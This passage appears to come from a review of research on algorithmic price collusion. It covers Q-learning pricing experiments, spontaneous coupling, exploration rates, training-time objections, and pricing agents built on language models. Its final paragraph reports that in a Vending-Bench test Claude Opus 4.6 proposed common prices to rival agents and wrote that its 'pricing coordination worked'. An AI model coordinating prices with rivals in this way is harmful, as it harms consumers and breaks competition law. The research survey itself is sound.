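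The profitable best replies are stronger evidence against collusion, because a threat that makes a one-period cut unprofitable does not deter a firm that can find a better plan. They are hard to reconcile with the 2020 experiment, where about half of the runs reached a Nash equilibrium along the path of play and firms lost only 0.2% on average by not playing a best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation considered only one-step changes in policy. Their training also differed, since they stopped after two million steps whether or not the policies had settled. In five pairs that they trained until the policies were stable, the gain from the best reply was smaller but still 10.4%.

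### High prices without punishment

Learners that cannot punish can still keep prices high. The epsilon-greedy learners of Wunder and colleagues had no memory of earlier moves, yet they cooperated much of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, worked out when this happens.

In their game, two players have $2 each and choose whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players then split it equally. With g = 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

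Banchio and Mantegazza used a continuous-time model of two Q-learners that start with identical tables and explore at a constant rate ε. There is a critical exploration rate:

ε* = 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

If ε is at or above the critical rate ε*, the learners always end up defecting. Below it, some starting values lead them to cooperate most of the time. For g = 1.8 the critical rate is 0.67, and with ε = 0.1 such learners prefer cooperation 99% of the time. For g = 1.2 the critical rate is only 0.18.

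They call the cause spontaneous coupling. The players explore independently, but each player's reward depends on both actions, so the errors in their Q-values become correlated. As a result, the players tend to switch between cooperation and defection at nearly the same time. While both defect, they rarely update the value of cooperating, so it stays high enough for both to return to cooperation, as with the learners of Wunder and colleagues.

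The problem disappears if the algorithm updates the values of all actions equally fast. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that such learners avoid dominated actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the other players do. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found a similar result in simulations of pricing. Short-sighted Q-learners charged high prices when they updated only the value of the price they had just charged. When they also used the profit that every other price would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level.

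Collusion also depends on when firms change their prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) simulated memoryless Q-learners with constant exploration rates in a market with 20 prices. The firms colluded less when their price changes were less synchronised or when they explored more, and the outcome was close to competitive when synchronisation was lowest. This fits the coupling explanation, because firms that change their prices at different times are less likely to switch together.

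In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied to Asker and colleagues that how the algorithms explored made the difference. They argued that learners that explore at random learn genuine collusion, unlike those that explore mechanically, as when very high starting Q-values make them try one price after another. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that learners sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible, and call this spurious collusion. By that standard, the almost perfect collusion they found in a 2020 check, where learners had high starting values and no random exploration, may have been spurious.

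Banchio and Mantegazza's model may explain why the memoryless learners in the 2020 experiment priced almost competitively. Those learners chose entirely at random at first and explored less over time. In the model, players that start out exploring this much settle on defection, and mutual defection stays stable as exploration falls. The high prices that appeared once the firms had memory therefore need another explanation.

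Some evidence also suggests that learners with suitable information respond to the incentives described in theories of collusion. Undercutting is more tempting when demand is high, and *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found that Q-learners reproduced the price cycles that these theories predict. But reproducing the cycles does not show that no learner has a better reply to its rivals' strategies, a test that most pairs in the 2026 study failed.

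### Would it matter in a real market?

At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tried, Q-learning agents took an average of 850,000 periods to reach stable prices. That is more than 2,300 years if firms change prices once a day, and about 1.6 years if they change them every minute. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that, with a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods add less than 0.1% to a firm's discounted total.

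During those 165 periods, the learners choose almost entirely at random. They still earn 0.280 per period on average, more than the competitive profit of 0.223, but only because most of the available prices are above the competitive price. If the prices were spread evenly around it, random choices would earn 0.172.

Some of the delay is unavoidable, because cooperation is not a best reply to a rival that often acts at random. In the two-price market with γ = 0.95, Pavlov becomes an equilibrium only when ε falls below 0.29. Making the firms more patient does not help either. In simulations by den Boer and colleagues, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as γ approached 1.

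Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem, but noted that profits start to rise long before learning ends and that firms could train their software in advance. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also calls learning in a live market impractical because Q-learning is so slow. A firm with pre-trained software could earn high profits from its first day, so the discounting objection would no longer apply.

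Learners collude much less when paired with a partner they did not train with. When Calvano and colleagues paired up learners from different runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. As the new pairs kept learning, it recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also re-paired learners, but with learning switched off. Prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale from the competitive price (0) to the joint-profit price (1). Den Boer and colleagues add that a firm cannot easily simulate its market in advance, because it has to learn about demand from real customers.

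A firm may also earn more by switching to a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a no-regret algorithm that favours prices that have earned well and does not use the rival's last price. They scored each algorithm by its discounted profit, on the same scale as the profit gain but with the training period included. At γ = 0.9999, a Q-learner scored 0.49 against another Q-learner, while Exp3 scored 0.62 against a Q-learner, which scored 0.26. Each firm therefore had a reason to replace its Q-learner. At γ = 0.95 the choice made almost no difference, because neither algorithm had time to learn.

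Both firms in the original experiment also used the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and started at the same time. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. However, *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) found that collusion can increase when firms have different pricing technology, so collusion may not require identical technology.

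The number of available prices matters too. In Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, where two firms take turns setting prices, Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria when there are few prices. With more prices, they increasingly end up in price cycles that stay above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 70% even with 100 prices, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who fixed training at two million steps, found that prices fell to 0.24 on their scale. The shorter training probably explains part of the difference, since adding prices gives the agents many more table entries to learn.

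### Other algorithms and language models

Spontaneous coupling can also occur with algorithms other than Q-learning. Banchio and Mantegazza's model covers a broader class of algorithms that repeat successful actions and update the values of different actions at different speeds. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai found high prices with Upper Confidence Bound, an algorithm that favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Their firms' experiments became coordinated even though the algorithm cannot punish rivals. The opposite result also extends beyond Q-learning. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) concludes that learners that avoid dominated actions cannot collude in the same kind of market as the 2020 experiment.

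Tabular Q-learning is slow largely because it updates one table entry at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that deep reinforcement learning reached collusive strategies faster than tabular Q-learning, though only in some runs.

Only some of the tests for collusion carry over to neural networks. Researchers can still pair any two algorithms that were trained separately, and can look for profitable replies to any fixed policy. But the finding that prices return from every state relies on a table with 225 states, where the prices set by two fixed policies must eventually repeat. It does not show how a neural network would respond to a price cut.

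Pricing agents based on large language models do not need long training in the market itself. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

Such agents can also talk to each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by the company Andon Labs on Vending-Bench, a test in which AI models run simulated vending-machine businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". This was price-fixing by explicit agreement, which competition law already targets. The Q-learners in the pricing experiments could not make such an agreement, because each could observe only the other's prices.
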